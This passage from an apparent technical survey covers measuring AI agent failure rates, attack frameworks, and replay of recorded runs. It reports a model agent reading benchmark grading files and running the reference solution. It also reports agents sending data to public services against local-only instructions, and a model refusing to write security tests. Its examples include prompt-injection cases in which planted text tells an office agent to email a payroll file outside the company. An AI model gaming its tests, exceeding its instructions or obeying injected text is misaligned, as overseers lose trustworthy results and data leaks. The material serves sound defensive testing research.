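or about 1 per cent. A tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again. Ten safe retries rule out very little, because the exact interval for zero failures in ten runs extends up to 31 per cent.

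These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, lists several ways these assumptions can fail. Some providers store an answer and return it for an identical prompt, so 20 runs may contain only one real test. A provider may also update the model partway through the runs. The interval doesn't account for a judge's mistakes either, so the tester has to check the answers the judge flags.

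### Leaving out the run that found the failure

The run that first produced a failure should not count towards its rate, because the tester chose the prompt for having failed. If a search tries 10,000 prompts once each, and each has a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, about ten will fail. Those ten will have an observed failure rate of 100 per cent, but their true rate is still 0.1 per cent.

Suppose the tester takes one of the ten and runs it 20 more times without a failure. The correct count is 0 out of 20, which gives an interval from 0 to 17 per cent. If the tester also counts the run that found the failure, the result is 1 out of 21, or nearly 5 per cent, with an interval from 0.12 to 24 per cent, which excludes the true rate of 0.1 per cent.

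The same bias appears when a search runs each prompt several times and reports the one that failed most often. If 1,000 prompts each had a true failure rate of 10 per cent, about two of them would fail at least seven times in 20 runs by luck, giving measured rates of 35 per cent or more. The solution is to choose the prompt first, decide how many new runs to make, and calculate the rate from those runs alone.

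### What open weights add

With access to a model's weights, a tester can calculate how likely the model was to write a recorded answer without waiting for it to appear again. The model reads the prompt and the recorded answer, and gives the probability of each token in the answer given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

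If every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the probability of getting exactly the same answer again is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. On average, that would take nearly 38,000 runs.

Unsafe answers can be common even if the recorded one is improbable, because the same dangerous instructions can appear in a vast number of wordings, whose probabilities add up. About 13,000 different unsafe answers, each as likely as the recorded one, would together give a failure rate of 35 per cent. The probability of one recorded answer is therefore only a lower bound on the failure rate. Adding the probabilities of other unsafe answers raises the bound, but the tester will rarely find enough of them to get close to the true rate.

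The bound is much more useful when the unsafe part is short. If an agent needs only ten tokens to issue a forbidden command, and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the command is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The agent's later output doesn't matter if issuing the command is itself a violation. The same applies to an answer whose opening words violate the safety property.

The token probabilities must reflect the settings used in deployment. Temperature changes them, and some systems exclude the least likely tokens, which can make a recorded answer impossible to generate. The probabilities also help with exact replay under greedy decoding, because they show where the top two tokens were nearly tied. A replay on different hardware is most likely to diverge at those points.

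### Stopping a test early

Each run of an agent can cost several dollars, so testers want to stop once the answer is clear. But if they check an ordinary 95 per cent interval after every run and stop as soon as it supports a conclusion, they will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time, because each extra check is another chance to stop on a misleading result. Sequential tests correct for these repeated checks.

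In Bhardwaj's framework, AgentAssay, the user sets the lowest acceptable pass rate, θ. After a fixed number of runs, the agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate is at or above θ, and fails if the whole interval is below θ. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. AgentAssay normally uses the Wilson interval, which is usually slightly narrower than the exact one. If θ is 85 per cent and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs, the interval is about 79 to 96 per cent, so the result is inconclusive. If it passes 180 of 200 runs, the lower end just reaches 85 per cent and the agent passes.

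The sequential version uses a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two possibilities: that the pass rate is θ, and that it is lower by an amount δ. After each run, it updates the score

Λ = sum of log [P(result if the rate is θ − δ) / P(result if the rate is θ)]

Bhardwaj's example uses θ = 90 per cent and δ = 10 percentage points, with a 5 per cent chance of failing a good agent and a 10 per cent chance of passing a bad one. Every passing run lowers the score by 0.12, and every failing run raises it by 0.69. The test ends with a pass when the score falls to −2.25 or a fail when it rises to 2.89. An agent that never fails a run therefore passes the test after 20 runs, and one that fails its first five runs fails the test.

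Bhardwaj says that the sequential test takes 52 runs on average if the true rate is 90 per cent and 34 if it is 80 per cent, compared with 109 for a test of fixed length. The paper's own formulas give about 54 in both cases. A standard calculation for testing one rate against a threshold gives about 100 runs for the fixed-length test, so the sequential test needs roughly half as many. The difference is smaller if the true rate lies between 80 and 90 per cent, where the sequential test needs around 80 runs.

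In the paper's headline result, the sequential test used 78 per cent fewer runs than the fixed test, stopping after 22 on average instead of 100. However, every run passed, which is the easiest case for a sequential test. Bhardwaj's experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still in preparation, so the paper doesn't show how quickly the method detects a real decline.

AgentAssay also compares "fingerprints" of agents' behaviour, such as which tools they used and how many steps they took. The paper reports that these detected changes in behaviour 86 per cent of the time, while pass/fail tests detected none. The pass rate never changed, so the pass/fail tests had nothing to detect, and the changes that the fingerprints detected were not failures. The claimed saving of 100 per cent comes from reusing old recordings, which, as the paper acknowledges, can't reveal how a new version behaves.

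Wald's method works well for checking a repair. Suppose a prompt had a failure rate of 35 per cent and the developer claims to have reduced it to 5. With a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction, the test rejects the claim if the first two runs both fail, and accepts it if the first eight are all safe. Accepting the claim means only that 5 per cent fits the results much better than 35. The prompt may still fail once in every 20 runs, and estimating the actual rate would require a separate set of runs.

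### Does fixed decoding hide failures?

Joshi and colleagues argue against making deterministic output the default aim. A language model defines a range of possible answers, and greedy decoding shows only one. If the most likely answer to a prompt is a refusal but 5 per cent of sampled answers are unsafe, a tester using greedy decoding will probably see no failure, however often they repeat the test. A product that uses sampling and receives that prompt a million times would give about 50,000 unsafe answers.

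Their measurements are less convincing than this argument. In one comparison on reasoning problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill solved 67 per cent with greedy decoding and 82 per cent with sampling. But the sampled score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct, while greedy decoding had only one attempt. The caption also describes the values as "simulated", so they are weak evidence about how real models behave.

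The argument is a good reason not to rely on greedy decoding alone, but it isn't a reason to avoid deterministic software. With batch-invariant arithmetic and a saved seed for each run, a tester can sample thousands of different answers and still reproduce any one of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical output is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits. They also warn that it makes a known attack more reliable.

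Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars when resources allow, and FP32 for a single greedy run. For a safety test, the decoding settings should match those of the deployed product. If the product uses greedy decoding, failures that appear only under sampling may never reach its users. Even then, the Feynman experiment suggests repeating the prompt under different server loads.

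## Finding and confirming unsafe actions by AI agents

To measure a failure rate, a tester must first decide which event counts as a violation. For a chatbot, that event is the answer. An agent can also send email, move money or delete files, and several steps separate a harmful instruction from a harmful result. For example, a document that an office agent is summarising might tell it to send the payroll file outside the company, which it must never do.

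| Event | What the record shows | Has the agent broken the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The document asks the agent to send the file | No, because the tester wrote the document |
| Attempted call | The model asks the email tool to send the file, but a filter blocks the call | No, though it would break a stricter rule against trying |
| Completed call | The email tool reports that it sent a message | Probably, but the attachment may be missing or the tool's report may be wrong |
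| Changed state | The mail server holds a message to an outside address with the file attached | Yes |

A changed state is usually the strongest evidence of a violation, but some violations leave the state unchanged. Reading a private key doesn't alter the key, and an agent that reveals a password in its reply changes nothing on any server. A checker that compares only the state before and after the run would miss both, as well as an agent that deletes a folder and restores it before the run ends.

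Many tests count a violation before one has occurred. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* that most existing approaches confuse an unsafe request, an attempted action or a statement of intent with an actual violation.

### How VERA builds and checks a case

Feng and colleagues built a testing framework called VERA to avoid this confusion. Each VERA case has a goal that describes one specific violation, a script that sets up the initial state, and a checker written in Python. If the goal is to steal a password, for example, the script might put an email containing a password in the agent's mailbox. After the run, the checker reads the trace and the final state of the environment, and returns 1 if it finds the violation and 0 if it doesn't.

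VERA generates its cases automatically. A language model first sorts about 800 research papers into 124 kinds of harm, 77 attack methods and 30 types of environment, such as email or payments. VERA then combines these and removes duplicates and unworkable combinations, which leaves 39,078 candidate goals. Feng and colleagues kept 1,600 complete cases. A language model writes the goal, set-up script and checker for each case, but VERA saves the set-up script and runs it unchanged every time, so every run of a case starts from the same state.

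The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated set of 12 containers that includes local email, code-hosting, payment, messaging and search services. A gateway between the agent and its tools logs every call, the tool's real result, and the result the agent received. The two results can differ because the gateway can add hostile text to the real result or replace it. Another language model, the test driver, plays the user for up to ten turns and adapts its messages to what the agent does.

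The checker first uses the state of the environment, if the violation would show there, for example as a new payment or a changed file. Otherwise, it uses the logged tool calls. It relies on the agent's words only when the words themselves are the violation, as when the agent reveals a password. The agent's words come last because an agent may say it refused after making the harmful call, or say it complied when it did nothing.

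A checker that ranks evidence in this way can miss temporary harm. If an agent makes a payment and then reverses it, the final balance looks normal. The tool log contains both calls, but the checker will find the violation only if it also examines the payment records.

### What VERA's success rates measure

Feng and colleagues tested four agent frameworks, which are programs that connect a language model to tools and carry out its calls. They ran each case in three versions. The benign version contains only a legitimate task. In the single-channel version, the driver sends hostile messages as the user. In the multi-channel version, the driver can also put hostile text into tool results.

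| Version | What counts as success | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-channel | The violation occurred | 95.2% | 91.1% | 82.8% | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| Multi-channel | The violation occurred | 93.1% | 95.8% | 89.1% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| Benign | The agent completed the task | 80.1% | 69.1% | 58.0% | 74.8% | 70.5% |

The high attack figures are only as reliable as the 1,600 checkers, and Feng and colleagues report no human audit of them. They stress that the checkers are deterministic, which also means that a faulty one gives the same wrong verdict every time. For example, a badly written checker for leaked passwords might search outgoing mail for the word "password" and flag a message in which the agent declines to share one. VERA rewrites a checker that crashes or does not match the tools' format, but that step doesn't catch one that runs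 without errors and tests the wrong thing.

Two easy tests would catch many such errors. Each attack checker should return 0 on a run in which the agent did nothing wrong, and 1 on a run scripted to commit the violation. People could also read a random sample of the checkers alongside the runs they scored.

VERA can also miss real violations. It runs the checker only when the driver reports success. This guards against false reports of success, but when the driver reports failure, VERA records that no violation occurred without checking. If the agent made a harmful change that the driver missed, the run counts as safe. These missed violations make the attack figures too low, while an overly broad checker makes them too high, and the paper doesn't show which effect is larger. Running the checker after every attack would fix the undercount with little extra work.

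The gap between the benign and single-channel averages is 20.1 percentage points. Feng and colleagues say this gap isolates the effect of the adaptive driver, but the two averages use different success criteria. A benign run succeeds only if the agent completes the whole task correctly, which may involve several conditions, while an attack succeeds if the agent makes one harmful change. An agent that often fails long tasks could therefore show a large gap regardless of what the driver did. Feng and colleagues note that the benign criterion is stricter when they explain why the benign average is low.

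One would measure the effect of an attack by applying the same violation checker to runs with and without the attack, and the effect of adapting by comparing the driver with a fixed series of hostile messages.

Comparisons between frameworks are also uncertain. All three versions count a run that breaks down for technical reasons as unsuccessful, and OpenClaw had more of these breakdowns than the others. Its lower attack figures may therefore be partly due to breakdowns and not only to caution. In the single-channel version, the frameworks that did best on benign tasks were the easiest to attack. Breakdowns could also help explain this pattern, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that capable agents are more vulnerable. In the multi-channel version, Claude Code did best on benign tasks but had only the third-highest attack figure. The paper names no Anthropic models, so the Claude Code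 column should not be read as a result about Claude models.

These problems affect the averages more than individual findings. VERA's released data include the checker, tool log and conversation for each run that Feng and colleagues kept. A reader who examines one case and agrees with its checker has good evidence of that violation, even if other checkers are faulty.

### Tracing data to a dangerous operation

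VERA tests an agent from the outside. If the source code of the agent's tools is available, a search can instead start from operations an attacker could misuse, such as running a system command, querying a database or opening a file by name. It then uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to look for paths by which untrusted text could reach one of these operations without an adequate check. Security researchers call this flaw a taint-style vulnerability because they refer to untrusted data as tainted.

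A route found in this way is only a candidate, because there may be no prompt that leads the model to call the right tool with a dangerous value. The same is true of findings from a concolic tester that treats the model's reply as a free input. The tools described here look for such a prompt, run the whole agent on it, and check whether the dangerous operation occurs.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, used AgentFuzz to search for prompts that make an agent carry out a dangerous operation. AgentFuzz extracts chains of function calls that end in such an operation. A language model then uses the function names, which usually describe what the functions do, to write a prompt that should trigger the chain. AgentFuzz scores each prompt by the code that the agent executed, how well the prompt's meaning fits the target function, and how close the run came to the dangerous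 operation. It then revises either the task that the prompt describes or the value that will reach the agent's tool.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for dangers that arise only when an agent uses several tools in a row. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they execute code from an unknown source.

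Agents often skip a step or choose another tool, so ChainFuzzer first revises a prompt until the agent follows the intended chain of tools in five consecutive runs. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent followed the chain in 27 per cent of runs with the original prompt and 95 per cent after the revisions. ChainFuzzer then adds a test input designed for the operation at the end of the chain and applies a separate checker for each type of operation.

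*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. It starts with two passes of static analysis, one to find possible routes to a dangerous operation and one to work out which tool the agent would have to call. It then runs a real agent against a copy of the server with added monitoring code, which logs every dangerous operation and the values it received. If the agent picks the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewrites the task in the prompt. If the agent picks the right tool but the value does not reach the dangerous operation, VIPER-MCP changes the value.

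Sun and colleagues found that agents often corrected odd-looking values before passing them to a tool. Calling the tool directly with such a value can therefore produce a failure that the agent would have prevented. The monitoring code shows what reached the operation, regardless of what the agent reports sending.

| Tool | What it searched | Confirmed vulnerabilities | CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
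| AgentFuzz | 20 agent applications | 34, in 14 applications | 23 |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 agent applications with 998 tools | 365, in 19 applications | none reported |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 MCP server repositories | 106 | 67 |

A CVE number is an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so it is some evidence that someone outside the research team accepted the finding. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) applies a similar search to a different danger, prompts that make an agent use excessive computing resources. It reports 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents, with 15 CVE numbers. These figures come from the papers, and more CVE numbers may have been assigned since.

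### How many static candidates survive

Only ChainFuzzer's results allow a rough estimate of how many candidates lead to confirmed vulnerabilities. Static analysis and a language-model filter produced 2,388 candidate chains. ChainFuzzer found a stable prompt for 2,213 of these (93 per cent) and confirmed 365 distinct vulnerabilities, about 15 for every 100 candidates. The share of chains that led to a confirmed vulnerability may be higher, because several chains can lead to the same one.

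Most of the other candidates described real data flows. Wu and colleagues checked 200 chains by hand and found that every link between tools was real in 183 of them. Data can therefore flow from one tool to the next without being exploitable, or at least without ChainFuzzer finding a way to exploit it.

Liu and colleagues compared AgentFuzz with LLMSmith, an earlier tool that reports static call chains as vulnerabilities without running them. They report that all of AgentFuzz's findings were correct and that its precision was 33 times that of LLMSmith, which implies that about 3 per cent of LLMSmith's findings were correct. Static analysis of agents is imprecise partly because they are usually written in Python, where the function to be called may be determined only while the program is running.

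Sun and colleagues do not give the total number of static alerts for their large scan, so VIPER-MCP's survival rate cannot be calculated. The scan found 106 vulnerabilities in 39,884 repositories, or 0.27 per 100 repositories, but this is not a survival rate because the denominator is repositories rather than alerts, and many repositories may have produced no alert.

In another test, on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 that two experts had judged free of them, VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms and missed 10 of the vulnerable servers. However, 67 of the vulnerable servers were in the set because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws. If it found all 67 again, it missed 10 of the other 63, and that 16 per cent is a fairer estimate of its miss rate than the reported 7.7 per cent.

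"Confirmed" means different things for different findings. For most types of operation, ChainFuzzer's checker requires a visible effect, such as a marker in the output. For system commands, it requires only that the input reach the function that runs them. System commands account for 121 of the 365 findings, so about a third of the findings were confirmed without evidence that the operation had an effect. Sun and colleagues required an observable effect for the 106 findings in their large scan, although a language model made the final judgement from the logs.

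Whether a finding is a real threat also depends on which inputs the search is allowed to use. In 225 of ChainFuzzer's findings, the hostile input came from the user, and in the other 140 it came from outside material such as a web page. A hostile user is a real threat to an agent on a company's server, but someone who persuades an agent on their own computer to run a command gains nothing if the agent has no more privileges than they do. VIPER-MCP excludes tools whose purpose is to run arbitrary commands, which removes some of these doubtful cases.

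A successful run also does not establish a failure rate. ChainFuzzer's five consecutive successes show that the agent follows the chain of tools, not that the violation occurs each time. To measure how often the violation occurs, Wu and colleagues made five attempts at each of 100 vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed. The original test inputs triggered the violation in 18 per cent of attempts, and altered versions did so in 89 per cent. Neither figure applies to new candidates, because the sample contained only confirmed vulnerabilities. The difference suggests that a tester who tries only an obvious harmful input will often see the model refuse it and wrongly conclude that the tool behind the model is safe.

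### The resemblance to concolic execution

Like concolic execution, these tools target a particular place in the code, run the program, compare the trace with the intended path, and use the difference to choose the next input. AgentFuzz even has to satisfy ordinary branch conditions. In one agent, the dangerous operation ran only if the tool's input contained certain text.

The main differences are that another language model replaces the solver, proposing prompts and learning from failed runs, and that a path is a series of function or tool calls. The search also usually works backwards from the dangerous operation, instead of starting from a run and exploring its untried branches.

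When one of these tools fails to find a prompt, the reason may be that its language model was not capable enough or refused the task. Sun and colleagues tried five smaller models in the roles that write, revise and score prompts. VIPER-MCP triggered vulnerabilities in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers with GPT-5.4-mini, depending on which model ran the agent, but in at most two of the same servers with Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to write the tests.

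### What the operating system records

A log of tool calls can leave out much of what an agent does. If the agent runs a script, the log contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files the script opened or the computers it contacted. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. System calls are the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

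For security testing, AgentSpy applies fixed rules to each system call. The rules cover reading passwords and keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges, and connecting to hosts not on a list for the task. An alert names the rule, the program and the call that broke it, so a person can check the verdict without relying on a language model.

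Bühler and colleagues tested these rules with malicious "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a task. They took one case from each of five attack categories and ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without. The agent carried out the harmful action in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these. It raised no alert in the other 32 runs, including the seven in which the agent received the instruction but did not carry it out, so the instruction alone did not trigger an alert.

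All four misses came from the backdoor category. The script changed a setting inside the workspace, where the agent was allowed to write, and the setting would do harm only if the agent used it later. A rule that is applied to one system call at a time cannot detect this. The overall detection rate of 78 per cent depends heavily on the choice of cases, because AgentSpy detected every harmful run in four categories and none in the fifth. It raised no false alarms in 32 runs, which is encouraging, but the exact 95 per cent interval for the false-alarm rate still extends to about 11 per cent.

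System calls also reveal less than VERA's checks do about what a program's actions mean. If a program opens a private key and then connects to an unknown host, it has probably sent the key, but an encrypted connection hides what it sent. A checker with access to the mail server can read the message itself. A careful test would collect both kinds of evidence, because they complement each other.

### Passing runs that read the grading files

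AgentSpy also detected behaviour that no attacker had induced. Bühler and colleagues ran Codex with three language models on 77 ordinary tasks, three times each. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. In six of these, the agent read the test files used to grade its work during at least one run. In one case, it read the tests before writing its solution. In two, it ran the benchmark's reference solution instead of working out the answer.

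All of these cases involved one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which read the grading files in 22 per cent of its 27 combinations (out of 88 in total). A checker that looked only at the final answer would have passed all of these runs, but a correct answer obtained this way is weak evidence that the model could solve the task.

Whether reading the files was a violation depends on what the agent was told. The benchmark left the files where the agent could open them, which is a fault in the test environment. If the agent had no rule against reading them, the record proves that it read them but not that it broke a safety property. AgentSpy's published rules did not flag these cases automatically. Two of the researchers read summaries of all 88 cases and agreed on 86.

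Some of their other labels are disputable. They counted eight cases of network access unrelated to the task, including one in which an agent checking a bibliography for invented references searched the web for the entries. Many people would consider that sensible. The system calls establish that the search took place, but calling it "unrelated" is a judgement about what the task allowed.

### Containing a live test

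The tester has to let the agent change something in order to observe a changed state. If an action is blocked, the tester sees only an attempted call, and Bühler and colleagues point out that any later steps that depend on the action never happen. AgentSpy therefore lets an attack run to the end inside a virtual machine, which is useful only if the harm stays inside the machine.

An agent can send data to outside services without any hostile instruction. Bühler and colleagues describe two cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. In the other, several agents had instructions to use only local files, but a fault prevented them from reading each other's files, so they passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service.

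Containing a dangerous test requires both protecting the tester's computer and placing a barrier outside the agent's control that blocks every external connection the tester has not approved. AgentSpy's virtual machine keeps an agent from altering the computer it runs on, but agents could still contact live websites such as Crossref and Bing during the ordinary tasks. AgentSpy raises an alert when an agent connects to a host that is not on its approved list, but the list does not itself block the connection.

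Local substitutes for real services let the agent complete an action behind such a barrier. VERA's agents can send a message or make a payment because the mail and payment services run inside the sandbox. SkillDetonate, another recent tool that Bühler and colleagues describe, similarly replaces the contents of sensitive files with placeholders and reports a leak if data derived from one goes to an untrusted host. The placeholder shows what the agent took without exposing a real password.

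Before each series of runs, the tester should check that the sandbox still blocks unapproved outside connections, because its configuration may have changed. A harmless script can try to reach an outside address that the tester controls, and the runs should start only if the attempt fails. A separate monitor outside the sandbox should stop a run if any unapproved connection gets through.

Wu and colleagues note that some vulnerabilities will not appear if the sandbox blocks outgoing requests or lacks the right login details. A local substitute for a service may also accept a request that the real service would reject, making a harmless action look dangerous. A report should therefore state which services were real, which were substitutes and which connections the sandbox blocked.

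## Recording an agent's run so that it can be replayed

Confirming that an agent sent a forbidden file requires only one run and a check of the mail server. Investigating the failure or testing a repair usually means running the case again, and a second run can differ from the original for at least six reasons:

- **Model output.** Because of sampling and rounding, the model may write different words or choose a different tool.
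- **Tool results.** A search may return new pages, or a service may refuse a request that it accepted before.
- **The clock.** Logins expire, and a prompt that contains today's date will be different tomorrow.
- **Random numbers.** Tools use them to create login tokens and password-reset codes, and simulated services use them to decide when to fail.
- **Scheduling.** When two tools work in parallel, the order in which they finish can affect the agent's next step.
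- **Hidden state.** Some information that affects the run appears in neither the transcript nor the saved files, such as a list of cancelled logins that a program keeps in memory.

### Three kinds of replay

People use the word "replay" for three procedures that answer different questions.

In a full replay, the model outputs and tool results come from the recording, and only the agent's conventional code runs again. This shows what happened in the original run and whether the code still behaves the same way when it receives the same outputs and results.

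In a frozen-environment replay, the model runs live, but the tools and data are in the same state as in the original run. This shows whether the model would do the same thing again and, over many runs, how often.

A live rerun uses the current model and tools, so it shows whether the failure still happens. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that any difference from the original run can come from the agent or from changed tool responses.

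Suppose the office agent that must never send out the payroll file does so in a recorded run of four steps:

1. The agent reads a message that contains an instruction to send the payroll file to an outside address.
2. The model calls the file-search tool with the word "payroll".
3. The tool returns the location of the payroll file.
4. The model calls the email tool, which sends the file to the outside address.

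| Step | Full replay | Frozen-environment replay | Live rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | Recorded message | Same message | Whatever the mailbox contains now |
| Call the search tool | Recorded call | The model chooses again | The model chooses again |
| Receive the result | Recorded result | Recorded result, or a search of restored files | A search of today's files |
| Send the file | Recorded call and confirmation, with no email sent | The model chooses again, and a local mail server receives any email | The model chooses again, and a real email may leave the company |
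| A request that the recording doesn't contain | Happens only if the code or its inputs have changed, and should stop the replay | Needs a rule chosen in advance | The real tool answers |

A full replay of this run reaches the same email call every time, even if the model's developer has since fixed the fault, because the replay never runs the model. Repeating it therefore adds no evidence about the model beyond what the original run provided. A full replay would also reproduce any edits someone had made to the recording, so readers need a reason to trust the recording.

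*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, which places a proxy between the agent and the network. The proxy records each request and its response. During a replay, agrepl blocks all outside connections and returns the stored responses. Mudasiru reports a fidelity of 1.0 over 250 replays and a 98.3 per cent reduction in the median time per step. The fidelity figure measures how well the tool reproduces a recording, not whether the model would repeat its behaviour. A network proxy also can't record the computer's clock, local files or random numbers, because these don't pass through the network.

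The names of replay modes can also be misleading. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder with five modes, three of which run nothing. Its "exact" mode only reports whether the recording includes a fixed environment and a seed for every call.

### When the model asks for something new

In a frozen-environment replay, the model might search for "staff salaries" instead of "payroll", or look up the sender in the address book first. If the tester saved only the tools' original answers, the recording has no response to either request. Khatchadourian notes that a fixed list of responses is not enough in this case, and that the tester needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls. There are several possibilities:

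- The replay can stop and report the mismatch. This is safe, but it leaves the outcome unknown.
- It can return an error. The agent may then give up, which makes the run look safe even though the model never decided against sending the file.
- It can return the closest recorded answer. This may be reasonable for "staff salaries", but if the model searches for "holiday rota" and receives the payroll file, the replay itself may cause the violation.
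- It can run the real tool on a restored copy of the files, mailbox and address book. This is usually the best choice, but the tester must have saved the whole environment.

The replay software also needs a rule for deciding whether two requests are the same. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) hashes everything sent to the model, including the standing instructions and the tool definitions, so changing a single character makes a new request. Code that reads the current time passes in the system's permissive mode but fails in its strict mode, which identifies the event that caused the failure.

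Unmatched requests can be very common. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, reran a hosted model on recorded tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. Of 56 new model calls, 52 came after the run had left the recorded path. The sample is small, but it suggests a list of stored answers may support only the first step or two of a live run.

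Leaving out replays that stop early can distort the failure rate. Suppose a tester makes 20 frozen-environment replays using only stored answers. The agent sends the file in nine, refuses in three, and makes an unrecorded request in the other eight, which stops them. The failure rate among completed replays is 9/12, or 75 per cent. If the eight stopped replays had continued, the overall rate could have been anywhere from 9/20 to 17/20, or 45 to 85 per cent, so the tester should report all three counts.

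### Testing a repair with cut-point replay

Suppose a developer adds a check to the email tool and wants to know whether it would have stopped the agent from emailing the payroll file. A full replay can't show this, because it returns the recorded confirmation without running the tool. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) proposes cut-point replay, which takes some steps from the recording and runs the others live.

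Their tool, Chronicle, divides a run at the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides which part of its program to run next. Chronicle saves the input and output at each of these boundaries, and numbers repeated crossings so that the second model call is distinct from the first. In the payroll case, the developer would take the model calls and the search result from the recording and run only the new email tool. The tool would receive the recorded request to send the payroll file, and the test would pass if the tool refused it.

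Chawla and Koul built six small incidents: an oversized refund, an invoice in the wrong currency, a misread trade, an email to too many people, a payment to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. In the trade incident, a request worth about $1,000 became an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. For all six, the test failed with the original tool and passed both with the repaired tool and after harmless edits. A test that replayed every step from the recording failed in all these cases, because it never ran the tool.

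Recording added only 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008 per cent of an assumed 300-millisecond model call, and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage.

Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the code of the repaired tools to see what the tests would miss. The tests detected 51 of them. Of the 141 they missed, 110 made no difference to the tool's decision on the recorded input, and 31 changed only details that the tests don't check. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through, but each test covers only one input, so a check that blocked only orders for exactly 1,000 shares would pass the trade test.

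The main limitation is that all the model boundaries were simulated. A fixed program replaced the model and always gave the same output, even where Chronicle ran the model step "live". Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. Their results show that the replay mechanism works, but not how it performs with a real model whose output can vary between runs.

Chronicle only partly protects against such changes. It returns recorded answers in order and stops if the agent calls a recorded step more or fewer times than before. The check counts calls but, as the paper describes it, does not compare their contents. A live model that searched for "holiday rota" could therefore receive the stored payroll result. Chawla and Koul also acknowledge that the check misses reordered calls if their number stays the same.

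### Changing one step to find the cause

Replay can also help identify the decision that led to a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the recorded actions before a chosen step, changes that step, and reruns the agent from there many times. The change can be a new choice by the same model, an action set by the tester, a different tool result, an edited history or a different model.

In the payroll case, a tester could first let the model choose again at step 2, where it searched for the file. The agent might then send the file in 8 of 20 continuations. If the tester next keeps the recorded search and lets the model choose again only at step 4, the agent might send the file in all 20. The harm would then occur at step 4, but the outcome would already be settled by that point. Shah's rule is to select the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by more than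 chance would explain, rather than the step with the largest effect, because a new choice at an early step also leads to new choices at every later one.

Shah allows for the possibility that a hosted model will act differently on replay. The tool reports an action-match rate, which is how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. But, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, the paper gives no figure for it, so readers can't tell how faithful the replays were. Shah tested the method on synthetic runs with known causes. In one, a failure required mistakes at two steps, and the method gave them nearly equal shares of the blame, 0.44 and 0.45. The demonstrations used mocked tools, and Shah leaves real tools with side effects outside the method's scope.

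### Conditions for returning to the same point

Changing one step tells us little unless the replay first reaches the same point as the original run. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, give four conditions for this:

1. The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as before.
2. The agent's conventional code is deterministic, so the same state and the same answers always lead to the same next step.
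3. The recording contains every model output, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.
4. The replay returns a recorded answer only after checking the content and position of the request, and it also checks each replayed step against the recording.

SymTrace, a tool by Luan and colleagues, replays a recorded run up to a chosen step and then continues live, but stops at the first mismatch during replay. They tested it on 536 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together on web tasks. These were failures to complete the task, not safety violations, and a language model judged whether each new failure was the same as the original. With the model at temperature 0 and three attempts per case, SymTrace reproduced the failure in 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 68 per cent when starting from the beginning.

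The replayed part matched the recording every time, but the failing step ran live. In 71 per cent of cases, the replay reused only two or three events before that step. SymTrace's advantage in these cases was about 10 percentage points, compared with 26 when the replay reused nine or more events. Outside services also changed. In one case, Wikipedia's interface had answered the original request but returned a "too many requests" error for the new one.

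A successful rerun is weak evidence of a repair. Luan and colleagues restarted the failed tasks up to three times without any guidance, and 6.9 per cent succeeded. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

Replaying a tool's recorded response doesn't repeat the change that the tool made. Suppose the agent saved a draft email before the chosen step and tries to open it afterwards. The log shows that the tool saved the draft, but the live mail server doesn't have it. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a partial solution, which takes the earlier model and tool responses from a log and restores the workspace files to the version saved at that point. This method can't restore the state of another company's server.

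### State that a snapshot leaves out

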